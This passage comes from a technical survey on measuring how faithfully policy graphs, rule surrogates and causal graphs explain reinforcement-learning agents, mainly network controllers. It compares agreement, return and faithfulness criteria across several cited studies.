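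1. For each input, a small decision tree predicts the action from that input alone. Its split points become the thresholds between levels such as Low and High.
2. To explain an action, the software collects the states in which the agent took it, replaces the numbers with levels and groups similar states with K-means.
3. In each cluster, it keeps the most frequent combinations of levels until they make up a chosen share of the cluster.
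4. Any input that has the same level in all the remaining combinations becomes part of the condition, and the other inputs drop out.

The explanation takes the form "I do this action when" followed by one or more conditions. A language model translates the user's question into a database query but doesn't write the explanation. Terra and colleagues tried using three language models to write explanations and found that they left out some of the information and misdescribed the rest.

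To test an explanation, the software turns each condition into a rule. The rule's weight is the share of matching states in which the agent took the rule's action. In a new state, the software adds the weights of the matching rules for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If no rule matches, it uses the closest condition. Adding the weights has a drawback when conditions overlap, since two rules for lowering the bitrate with weights of 0.4 each would beat a single rule for keeping it with a weight of 0.7. Still, this weighting gave the highest agreement of the four tested, 68.3 percent on average.

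The comparison method, Hayes and Shah's Boolean minimisation, produced no explanation for the pole or the car, because every combination of levels had occurred under the actions to be described. On the other two tasks, its agreement was close to that of the clustering method (42.8 against 41.4 percent for the spacecraft and 72.0 against 72.6 percent for the antennas), and its average F1 was higher on both.

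### Thresholds and levels

Placing thresholds where the actions change improved agreement in every task, although by very different amounts. These figures are for two levels per input.

| Task | Agreement, median thresholds | Agreement, thresholds from trees | Uncovered, median | Uncovered, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 72.4% | 74.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Spacecraft | 33.8% | 49.0% | 27.6% | 6.8% |
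| Car | 68.3% | 81.8% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Antennas | 67.1% | 78.2% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Coverage improved steadily as the software kept a larger share of each cluster. Keeping only the most frequent 10 percent left 14.2 percent of states uncovered. Keeping 70 percent left 3.7 percent uncovered and gave the best agreement, 67.4 percent. Keeping whole clusters covered every state, but agreement fell to 63.1 percent and average F1 fell from 54.4 to 42.6 percent. This is probably because, in the fourth step, a single unusual state in a cluster is enough to remove an input from the condition, which makes the conditions broad and vague. Terra and colleagues conclude that infrequent states are most likely outliers. In a network controller, however, infrequent states include outages and sudden surges, so a summary that drops them omits the cases an operator may care about most.

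Using more levels per input helped up to a point. The next table shows averages over all four tasks, and its last column gives the number of conditions that appear under several actions.

| Levels | Agreement | Average recall | Uncovered states | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7% | 62.0% | 2.1% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 70.3% | 4.0% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 70.3% | 5.6% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 5.0% | 0.8 |
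| 6 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 5.5% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 6.7% | 0.3 |

The peak at five or six levels gives some outside support for SIA's default of five categories, though SIA places its boundaries at percentiles rather than where actions change.

The car results show why recall should be reported alongside agreement. With two levels, agreement was 87.9 percent, but average recall was only 62.7 percent. The car has three actions (push left, push right and don't push), and rules that never predict one of them cannot exceed 67 percent average recall, so the two-level rules may well have missed one action almost entirely. With five levels, agreement rose by less than four points and average recall by almost 29, both to 91.6 percent.

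Two refinements adjust the thresholds further, one to reduce conflicts and the other to raise F1. For the car with five levels, the F1 refinement raised agreement from 91.6 to 93.7 percent but increased the number of conflicts from 1.9 to 3.5. The conflict refinement reduced conflicts to 0.9 and raised agreement to 92.8 percent. The two refined rule sets achieved nearly the same return, and both did better than the original.

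All these agreement scores come from the logged decisions that produced the rules. Overfitting is probably mild for the basic method, since about 20 conditions summarize 10,000 decisions. It is a bigger concern for the refinements, which try many thresholds and keep the ones that score best on this log. Across all four tasks, searching for a higher F1 gained only about one point, and that gain could disappear on new episodes.

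### When agreement and return diverge

In the pole task, the rules agreed with the network in 73.2 percent of decisions, averaged over the settings in the first comparison, but earned only 17.4 percent of the best return. If the best return is the task's maximum of 500 steps, the pole fell after about 87. With only two actions, 73 percent agreement is roughly halfway between random guessing and a perfect match. Thresholds from trees gave slightly higher agreement than median thresholds (74.0 against 72.4 percent) but a lower return (14.7 against 20.1 percent of the best). Terra and colleagues attribute the failures to mistakes in a few critical states.

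The antenna agent shows the opposite pattern, with good returns at modest agreement.

| Controller | Agreement | Return over 20 steps | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, two levels, conflicts reduced | 70.4% | 10.88 | 98% |
| Boolean minimisation, two levels | 72.0% | 10.54 | 95% |
| Clustering, six levels | 78.9% | 9.94 | 90% |
| Clustering, six levels, F1 raised | 80.2% | 10.10 | 91% |
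| Neural network | – | 11.08 | 100% |

The rules with the lowest agreement earned the highest return of the four. This is possible partly because the reward has one part for signal strength above −110 dBm and another for signal quality above 13 dB, so a tilt of one degree changes the reward only if it moves users across one of these limits. Many disagreements therefore don't affect the reward. The best-performing rules also achieved better signal strength than the network, so they reached a similar total through a different trade-off. Terra and colleagues don't report how much the returns vary between runs, so the order of the four could be partly chance, but nothing in the results suggests that higher agreement brings a higher return.

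They recommend six levels to an operator who wants a representative explanation of the antenna agent, and two levels to one who wants to replace the network with rules. Matching the advice to the purpose seems right, and it means that neither number can substitute for the other.

### What the SymbXRL dashboard measures

Neither the SIA paper nor the SymbXRL paper reports how often its explanations agree with the agent's actions. The SymbXRL paper assesses the compactness and clarity of its explanations qualitatively, and its numerical results cover reward and training time. The SIA paper compares influence scores with SHAP and LIME, and measures speed and the reward gained by overriding the agent. It also criticizes Metis for producing trees of 3,200 to 5,000 nodes that take about 30 minutes to retrain. SIA's graphs are much smaller, but a size comparison is incomplete without knowing how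 well each method predicts the agent's actions.

In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) build policy graphs by grouping at most 500 logged steps into nodes, and choose a graph size that balances accuracy against readability. They checked the graphs against the policy in five tasks and found them at least as accurate as those of two earlier methods.

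The *SymbXRL Dashboard*, an interactive demonstration from IMDEA Networks, where SymbXRL's authors work, displays three percentages that resemble fidelity scores. Policy Consistency is the average probability of the most common next decision, given the current one. Effect Consistency is the average probability of the most common change in a measurement after a given transition. Explanation Stability is 1 minus the average change in the graph's edge probabilities since the previous checkpoint.

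Policy Consistency is the metric closest to agreement. If the average is weighted by how often each decision occurs, it equals the agreement of a simple predictor on the same data that built the graph. The predictor assumes that the agent will do what it usually does after its current action. A low value doesn't show that the policy is random, although IMDEA Networks presents the metric as a measure of how deterministic the policy is. For example, a network that always keeps 750 kilobits per second at low throughput and always switches to 1,200 at high throughput is fully deterministic. Its consistency at 750 would be only 50 percent if throughput rose after half of those decisions, because the graph leaves out throughput. A high value can be equally uninformative if the agent rarely changes its action.

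Effect Consistency describes how the environment responds to actions. A graph that predicts the agent's choices badly can still score 100 percent, for instance if a queue stays in its lowest quartile whatever the agent does.

Explanation Stability shows whether the graph has enough data for its averages to settle, which is useful during a cold start. The averages can settle on a wrong or useless description, so convergence doesn't justify the dashboard's claim that "explanations are reliable" at 100 percent stability. Suppose the graph has recorded 990 visits to a node, and the agent kept its action every time. An engineer then installs a retrained agent that always changes the action there. After ten more visits, the graph's probability of "keep" falls from 100 to 99 percent, and that of "change" rises from 0 to 1 percent. Explanation Stability for this node is 99 percent, although the graph's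 prediction was wrong on all ten visits. Old graphs are almost always stable because each new decision is a small fraction of the total count.

### A test for per-variable graphs

SIA already stores everything needed for a proper measurement. The test would run as follows.

1. Log many episodes with the network's weights fixed and the module that replaces actions switched off.
2. Build the graphs from some of the episodes and hold back the rest. The split has to separate whole episodes, because neighbouring decisions are so similar that a random split would put near-copies on both sides.
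3. Freeze the graphs and the percentile boundaries.
4. For each decision in the held-out episodes, look up the action distribution for the current label of every variable, combine the distributions and predict the most probable action.
5. Compare the predictions with the policy's actions.

The simplest way to combine the distributions is to average them, which SIA does anyway to obtain the baseline for its influence scores. But an average lets uninformative variables outvote an informative one. The alternative is to multiply:

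$$P(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_K) \propto p(a)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P_k(a \mid s_k)}{p(a)}$$

where p(a) is the action's overall share and K is the number of variables. A variable whose label doesn't change the action probabilities contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect. The formula is exact if the labels are independent of each other once the action is known. When variables are correlated, as throughput and download time are, it counts the same evidence twice. Actions with a count of zero also need a small positive value, or a single graph could veto them.

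Two reference points help readers interpret the score. The lower one is the agreement from always predicting the most common action. The streaming agent with forecasts chose 1,200 kilobits per second over 58 percent of the time, so graphs that predict its choice correctly in 60 percent of cases would barely improve on that baseline. The upper reference point is the best agreement that any predictor could achieve using all the labels together.

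The table applies the test to three controllers from earlier examples, assuming plenty of data. Each controller has five variables, and those not mentioned are unrelated to the action.

| Controller | Most common action | Graphs averaged | Graphs multiplied | All labels jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches bitrate at a throughput in the middle of the High bucket | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Lowers bitrate only if throughput and buffer are both low | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
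| Shifts capacity only if exactly one of two buffers is high | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first controller's missing ten points are lost because the labels merge readings on both sides of the switch. Splitting the record by variable loses nothing more, since multiplying the graphs does as well as using all the labels jointly. For the third controller, the labels jointly contain all the necessary information, but the split destroys it. The second controller loses nothing under multiplication, so multiplication can work even when two variables interact. Averaging fails in all three cases. In the first, the throughput graph gives 4,300 kilobits per second a probability of 100 percent at VeryHigh, but the other four graphs each give that bitrate only 30 percent, so the average is 44 percent and the prediction is wrong.

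A designer could use this separation to decide what to fix. If the joint score is far below 100 percent, the explanation needs better thresholds or more categories, and if the graphs score far below the joint score, it needs graphs of pairs of variables. Part of the first gap may have other causes, such as a policy that samples its actions or inputs that the labels omit. Pensieve, for example, receives eight past throughput readings, but the label reflects only the latest two. Using the network's most probable action would remove the effect of sampling.

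The joint score is hard to measure exactly, because five variables with 45 labels each have far too many combinations to tabulate, but two estimates can bracket it. Training a flexible model, such as a large ensemble of decision trees, on the labels and scoring it on the held-out episodes gives a lower estimate. Grouping the held-out decisions by exact combination and predicting the most common action in each group gives an upper estimate, which is too high because the prediction for a combination that occurs only once is always correct. If both estimates are well above the graphs' score, the split is lowering that score.

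### States that the policy rarely visits

The ordinary agreement score weights each state by how often the policy visits it. If a streaming agent's buffer is below four seconds in only 1 percent of decisions, an explanation that is wrong about all of those decisions can still score 99 percent. Yet stalls begin in these low-buffer states, and operators ask for explanations when something unusual has happened.

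Reporting agreement separately for each label, such as a VeryLow buffer, is an easy remedy if the log contains enough examples of each. Otherwise the researcher has to create more, for instance by using the explanation to control the system and recording the action the network would have chosen at every step. This measures agreement in the states that the explanation's mistakes lead to, which shows how far the errors accumulate. The researcher can also replay recorded outages or traffic from a different site.

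*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) queries the policy directly instead of using a surrogate. Starting from one decision, its algorithm changes the state variables and maps the connected set of neighbouring states in which the action stays the same. It also finds the smallest changes that lead to a different action. For a streaming network that switches from 2,850 to 4,300 kilobits per second at a throughput of 16 megabits per second, a search from 15.7 would find the switch 0.3 away and show where a single rule for the whole High bucket is wrong.

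The search is exact because it runs the network on each state instead of fitting a model to the network's outputs, and it covers states that never appear in a log. However, it explains only one decision at a time and requires discrete states, so throughput would have to be discretised. The number of neighbouring states also grows quickly with the number of variables, and some of these states may be impossible in practice, such as a full buffer right after a long stall. To check a rule set, it might be enough to search around a sample of decisions and count how often the rules and the network disagree on nearby states.

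### Training for fidelity

Researchers can also make fidelity part of the objective. Liu and colleagues argue that VIPER and similar methods favour reward over agreement, because they concentrate on states where a wrong action would be expensive. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return:

$$U - \eta\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde{\pi}(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

Here U is the discounted return, π and π̃ are the action probabilities of the network and the surrogate, and η is the weight given to fidelity. FIPE collects data with a mixture of the two controllers, fits a new surrogate and keeps it if it scores better on this combined measure. It stores at most ten candidates and discards the weakest after short tests.

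The experiments used battles in the computer game StarCraft II between two sides of three or eight marines. Like VIPER, its predecessor DAGGER collects data from the states the surrogate itself visits, but DAGGER does not weight those states by importance.

| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Wins, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGGER, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
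| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree matched the network far more often than VIPER's and won more games. In the larger one, agreement ranged only from 76.5 to 79.1 percent, while the share of games won ranged from 0.7 to 78.8 percent. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine differed by less than half a percentage point in agreement, so almost all of the difference in their performance must come from which decisions they got wrong. The two surrogates that won most of the larger battles are also hard to count as explanations, because a nearest-neighbour model consists of stored examples and a support vector machine with many inputs gives no short rule to read.

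*ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) builds on Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graphs and changes the agent as well as the explanation. Graphs with larger clusters of states have higher fidelity, so *ATA* trains the agent on abstract states, which makes large clusters easier to form. A second round of clustering ensures that the states in a cluster share the same action, so a user can tell the action from the cluster. The reported fidelity is up to 26.63 percent higher than the best previous method's, with rewards described as competitive.

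The graph explains a newly trained agent rather than the original. An operator whose existing scheduler behaves strangely learns nothing about it from a high-fidelity graph of its replacement, and retraining may have removed the behaviour that needed explaining. ATA is also partly an intrinsic method, so its fidelity score isn't directly comparable with those of post-hoc methods. Making an agent simpler raises fidelity even if the explanation method is no better. For example, an agent that always takes the same action is perfectly predictable.

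The objection is much weaker if the operator deploys the new agent. The graph then describes the controller in use, and a more predictable agent is an advantage, provided that it performs as well as the old one in the conditions that matter. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from the agent and how much from the clustering. Four measurements would show this, with ATA's clustering and a rival's each applied to both the ATA-trained agent and a conventionally trained one. If the rival's graphs improve just as much on the ATA-trained agent, the gain comes from the training.

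## What behavioural graphs can say about the network inside

Claims about a policy come in three kinds, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent lowers the bitrate in 90 percent of its visits to a low buffer | Counts from a log |
| Input dependence | The agent would have kept its bitrate if the buffer reading had been higher | Editing the input and running the network again |
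| Internal computation | The network estimates the time to the next stall before it picks a bitrate | Editing activations inside the network and watching the action |

The graphs in SIA and SymbXRL consist of counts, so they support claims about behaviour in the situations that the log covers.

### A variable that the network ignores

Suppose a streaming network receives throughput and buffer readings but chooses the bitrate from throughput alone. It picks 750 kilobits per second when throughput is Low and 1,200 when it is High, and each happens half the time. The buffer tends to fill when throughput is high, so the throughput and buffer labels match in 90 percent of decisions.

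| Throughput | Buffer | Decisions | Bitrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 450 | 750 |
| Low | High | 50 | 750 |
| High | Low | 50 | 1,200 |
| High | High | 450 | 1,200 |

The buffer graph predicts the action correctly in 90 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for a guess. The mutual information between buffer and action is also substantial. Without any label, the uncertainty about the action is 1 bit, and with the buffer label it falls to 0.47 bits, so

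$$MI = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Yet if someone reran the network on all 1,000 states with a different buffer reading, the action would never change.

SIA's influence score can rank a variable highest even when the network ignores it, because correlated variables lower each other's scores. For example, if the network ignores the buffer, download time always changes with throughput, and the throughput and buffer labels are both High, then throughput and download time score 0.034 each and the buffer scores 0.046.

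The table does contain the answer, because in the 100 decisions where the labels differ, the action follows throughput. Separate graphs omit that information. A joint record would be enough here, but only because the log includes both variables and they sometimes differ. If they always matched, we would have to edit one of them to find out which the network uses.

### Different networks with the same graph

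Conversely, it is easy to build two different networks whose graphs are identical. Let x be the throughput minus 3 megabits per second. Network A has one hidden unit, which computes x. Network B has two hidden units, which each compute x/2. Both networks add up their hidden units and pick 1,200 if the total is positive and 750 otherwise. They take the same action for every input, so their graphs are identical on any traffic, and editing the input can't distinguish them. Setting one hidden unit to zero does distinguish them, because network A then always picks 750, while network B makes the same choices as before.

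Trained networks show something similar. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy with a model checker, a program that works out exact probabilities for every state a system can reach. Then they trained 100 neural networks to imitate that policy, changing only the random seed. The model checker found that 82 of the networks behaved identically in every reachable state and were certain to complete all five jobs. Behaviour graphs built from long runs of these 82 networks would differ only by sampling noise.

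Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten inputs of each network by gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in an input. They print nine rankings that are each shared by at least two networks, covering 21 networks in total. If that list is complete, the 82 networks have 70 different rankings. But most differences between the nine printed rankings are small, with inputs moving up or down a few places. The top input in all nine is a flag for the end of the episode. That flag presumably has the same value whenever the taxi has a decision to make, so its gradient measures a reaction to a change that never occurs.

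Testing five of the networks on more than five jobs gave more convincing evidence of a difference. The table shows each network's probability of completing all the jobs.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Comparing graphs from five-job runs would have given an operator no reason to prefer network 2 to network 3. It is less clear whether the gradient rankings would have helped. Gross and colleagues leave it to future work to study how differences in ranking relate to particular changes in the environment.

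### Testing an explanation by editing the input

Researchers who used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, ran into the same problem earlier. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents based on the agents' saliency maps, and only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence. The paper then tested three hypotheses of its own by changing the state of the game.

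In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map was bright around a gap in the wall. This bright area faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right, so its brightness depended on where the gap was. The original map fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim for such tunnels, but under that explanation the bright area should have followed the gap when the bricks moved sideways.

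In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was bright in the saliency maps almost all the time. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, randomized it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, while the maps hardly changed. The network did depend on the score display, but the maps were no use for predicting how much each change would lower performance. The third hypothesis, that enemies light up more as they get closer, did not hold in the logged data, even before any intervention.

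Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change something relevant besides the variable under test. In streaming, it is just as easy to change too little and produce an impossible state. A chunk at 1,200 kilobits per second holds about 4.8 megabits, and downloading it in two seconds gives a throughput of 2.4 megabits per second. Suppose a researcher changes the throughput to 12 megabits per second and leaves the download time at two seconds. The inputs now imply a chunk of 24 megabits, although even a chunk at the top bitrate holds only about 17. This combination never occurred in training, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network normally behaves. Changing the download time to 0.4 seconds makes the state consistent again, but then the researcher can't separate the effects of the two inputs.

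Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this kind of test. A language model drafts an explanation using SHAP and other tools, then splits the draft into claims. For each doubtful claim, it edits the state or searches for a small change that alters the action, and runs the policy on the result. For example, to test the claim that the agent crafts a pickaxe because it is looking for iron, the language model can remove the iron-related inputs and check whether the agent still crafts the pickaxe. It then drops or rewrites the claims that fail.

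The experiments used three agents for Crafter, a survival game. One agent earned extra reward for diamonds, another for hoarding items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. A language model turned each explanation into five predictions about what the policy would do in edited states. The explanation was then scored by running the policy to see which predictions were right.

| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency |
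|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Full pipeline without tests | 17% | 0.99 |
| Pipeline with self-reflection instead of tests | 18% | 0.96 |
| Full pipeline with tests | 46% | 0.97 |

Rewriting the draft after reflection improved the results very little, so the tests on the policy probably account for most of the improvement. Some of it may come from the scoring, which uses the same kind of state edits. An explanation that reports a few simple edits leads to easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no control that made the same number of extra queries without aiming them at specific claims. Even with the tests, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

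A single edit can also make a true claim look false. Suppose a network that controls video streaming lowers the bitrate if throughput is low or if the last download was slow. When both are true, correcting either reading alone leaves the action unchanged, so two separate tests would suggest that neither input matters. Only changing both reveals the dependence. Kim and colleagues treat a test as inconclusive if it uses an impossible state or changes several factors at once. However, in their example of a refuted claim, removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action the same, which can also happen when another feature is enough to produce that action.

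### Causal graphs from logs alone

Editing inputs requires access to the network. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, try to get causal graphs from logged runs, as follows.

1. Experts choose variables that people understand, such as the number of enemy barracks in a strategy game.
2. For each ordered pair of variables, the software fits a model that predicts the change in one variable from the current value of the other and of all the rest. The model is a sum of many small regression trees.
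3. It estimates how the prediction would change if the candidate cause rose by one standard deviation from its average while the rest stayed the same.
4. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5 percent of these estimates have the same sign.

This is better than using separate counts. In the example of the ignored buffer, the buffer makes no difference once throughput is held fixed, so with enough data there should be no arrow from buffer to bitrate. But the sign test can miss effects that change direction, such as those of the two buffers in the earlier slicing example. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping the estimates by situation to find such cases.

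The method also assumes no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both ends of an arrow. Zhang and colleagues justify this by stating that the record includes all relevant state variables. That is achievable for arrows into the action of a network without memory, because the network's inputs are known and the software can record all of them. The assumption is much harder to accept for their main case, the strategy game MicroRTS, where the state is a 16-by-16 grid with 27 features per cell but the record keeps only counts of units. An enemy close to the base could make the agent lose workers and also prompt it to build fighters. Because the record omits positions, the number of workers could then appear to affect the number of fighters.

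Arrows between unit counts also depend on the rules of the game and the opponent's play, not just the policy. For example, one arrow in the graph runs from barracks to Light units, a type of fighter. Only barracks can produce Light units, so the same arrow could appear for many different players.

To evaluate the graphs, Zhang and colleagues predicted the agent's actions from the variables with arrows into the action.

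| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Pong for two players | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| Small version of MicroRTS | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

Building a graph took half a second or less, while two established causal discovery methods took up to 23 seconds. The accuracy is good, but it is evidence about behaviour, and a purely correlational model could be just as accurate. The test data also exclude cases where the graph has no arrow into the action. One could test the arrows directly by changing one input at a time and rerunning the policy, which would be easy in the two simplest tasks because their variables are the network's own inputs. For MicroRTS, Zhang and colleagues describe one simulated intervention, in which producing more of a heavy unit led to the loss of an enemy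 unit, as the graph had predicted.

Some arrows are not robust, since raising the required interval from 95 to 99 percent removed three of them. These included both directions of a trade-off between Heavy and Ranged units, which the paper uses to illustrate the agent's priorities. In a small study with eight experienced players, all eight answers about the agent's next moves were right with the causal graphs, compared with four of eight with SHAP values and earlier game states.

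Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour over the collected runs and say that the graphs are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

### Networks with memory

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, probed a recurrent controller for industrial air compressors with hand-made inputs, such as rising demand forecasts at various pressures. They conclude that pressure and forecasts dominate its decisions. Many of the inputs were extreme cases absent from the training data, which makes them more useful for checking safety than for learning what drives ordinary decisions. A recurrent network also carries a memory from one decision to the next, so its response to the same input could change with the contents of that memory.

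*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a way to examine the memory itself. The method inserts discrete elements into a trained network so its memory can take only a finite number of values. The result is a state machine in which each memory state has an action and each observation leads to a next state. A standard algorithm can then shrink the machine by merging equivalent states.

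In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found the small machines misleading. One state could cover game frames in which a person would see nothing in common, because the algorithm preserves the machine's outputs but not the meaning of its states. The researchers went back to the large machines and looked for decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. At each one, they tried deleting all but one branch and checked whether performance suffered.

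| Task | Decision points, large machine | After deleting branches | Score before and after | Decision points, merged machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 and 1,820 | 30 |
| Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 and 3,060 | 21 |
| Pole on a cart | 6 | 2 | 500 and 500 | 2 |
| Lunar lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 and 172.2 | 41 |

In all seven Atari games they studied, the policy could be cut down to a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen. This works because the games were deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same frames. Someone reading the merged machine for Space Invaders would find 30 places where the observation seems to matter, and none of them was necessary for the score. (The original networks did branch at these points. Deleting a branch creates a new policy, so the result shows that the responses were unnecessary, and leaves open what triggered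 them.)

A graph of behaviour would be equally misleading for an agent that plays from memory. If an enemy is always on the left at step 40 and the agent always fires then, the label "enemy left" predicts the shot perfectly. As with the ignored buffer, the label and the action share a common cause, which here is the step number. Moving the enemy at step 40 would reveal this, because the agent would still fire. For a recurrent bitrate controller, researchers could copy the memory from one viewing session into another with the same current readings. If the chosen bitrate changes, the memory affects the choice, and a graph based on current labels is missing part of the cause.

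### Plans inside a network

An agent can seem to look ahead because it has learned reactions that usually turn out well, or because it works out a series of actions and their consequences before it moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no explicit model of the game, and nobody programmed it to plan.

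The analysis began with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own steps. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed information about its future moves.

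Next, they combined the predictions for all squares into a map, where the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes developed as the network computed. In one puzzle, a longer route that worked replaced a short one that was blocked. Some routes grew forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets.

Finally, they altered the activations that represent the plan, and the agent formed and carried out the plan they had chosen. This step was essential because a probe has the same weakness as the buffer graph. Information can be present in a network's activations and predict its actions without the network using it.

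The approach requires a good guess about what to look for. Bush and colleagues expected the network to store plans square by square, and its layers have the same 8-by-8 layout as the board. A bitrate controller has no such layout to guide the search, but the same steps would apply to the forecast-aware streaming agent. Its policy graph can't show whether it plans, because a network can react to a forecast without considering any sequence of bitrates. Researchers could train a probe to predict the bitrate the agent will choose two chunks ahead, then change the corresponding activations and see whether the current choice changes too.

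### Graphs made of neurons

Graphs can also represent the network itself. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) represents each neuron as a node and weights the edge between two neurons by the correlation of their activations over a set of states. It ranks the neurons with PageRank, which gives a high score to nodes with strong links to other high-scoring nodes.

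They applied this to a taxi agent and compared the states involved in completing one job with those involved in completing two. For two jobs, the top-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. When they cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. For one job, the top inputs were fuel, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of jobs done, and cutting them reduced the probability to zero.

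The cuts show that the network needs these inputs in some sense. However, cutting an input's connections has the same effect as setting it to zero, so the cut is an edit to the input and can create a state that never occurs. In the first job the destination is always the same, so it can't help the agent tell situations apart. The network may have come to rely on that constant. Gross and Spieker also don't report what happens when they cut low-ranked inputs, which might break the policy as well.

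The graph for one job is built from only 12 states. With so few states, two unrelated and normally distributed activations have a correlation above 0.58 or below −0.58 in 5 percent of cases. The second agent's network has 2,048 hidden neurons, which form about 2.1 million pairs, so roughly 100,000 strong links could appear by chance.

Even with plenty of data, an edge in this graph is a correlation. Two neurons that respond to the same input are correlated even if neither affects the other. Replacing variables with neurons brings the graph closer to the network's computation, but claims about that computation still require changing one neuron's activation and observing the others.

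### Fidelity to what?

Surrogates raise another question about what an explanation describes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The table gives R², the share of variance a model accounts for.

| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate against the network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Network against real costs | 0.87 |
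| Linear model trained on real costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate against real costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate imitates the network well but predicts real costs worse than a linear model fitted without the network. If both linear models are least-squares fits scored on the same data, the gap of 0.11 must come from errors in the network that are linear in the inputs, which the surrogate copied. Copying these errors is correct for someone who wants to understand the network, and is a problem only if a reader treats the surrogate as a description of medical costs. Similarly, a rule extracted from a bitrate controller, such as "At low throughput, choose 300", may describe the controller accurately but be bad advice about streaming.

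People who agree that an explanation should describe the model can still get opposite results from different tests of its faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common criteria, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both of these measure how far the model's score for its decision falls when inputs are removed. Sufficiency keeps only the inputs named in the explanation, so a small drop is good, while comprehensiveness removes those inputs, so a large drop is good.

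A variant of the earlier redundant controller shows how they can conflict. Suppose the probability of lowering the bitrate is 0.1 in normal conditions. Low throughput or a slow download, or both, adds 0.7, and a low buffer adds 0.1. When all three conditions hold, the probability is 0.9. Removing an input here means replacing it with a normal reading.

| Input named in the explanation | Probability with only that input | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
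|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Buffer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Throughput is by far the better explanation when measured by sufficiency, but the buffer is better when measured by comprehensiveness, because the slow download makes up for the missing throughput reading.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that they differ in which inputs they compare, what response they count as favourable and how they combine the results. They argue that requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle these choices, because an explanation that only names an input could mean that the input is enough for the decision or that the decision would change without it. They think the choices should depend on how the explanation will be used, and they work through the example of the legal notices that US lenders must send when they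 refuse credit.

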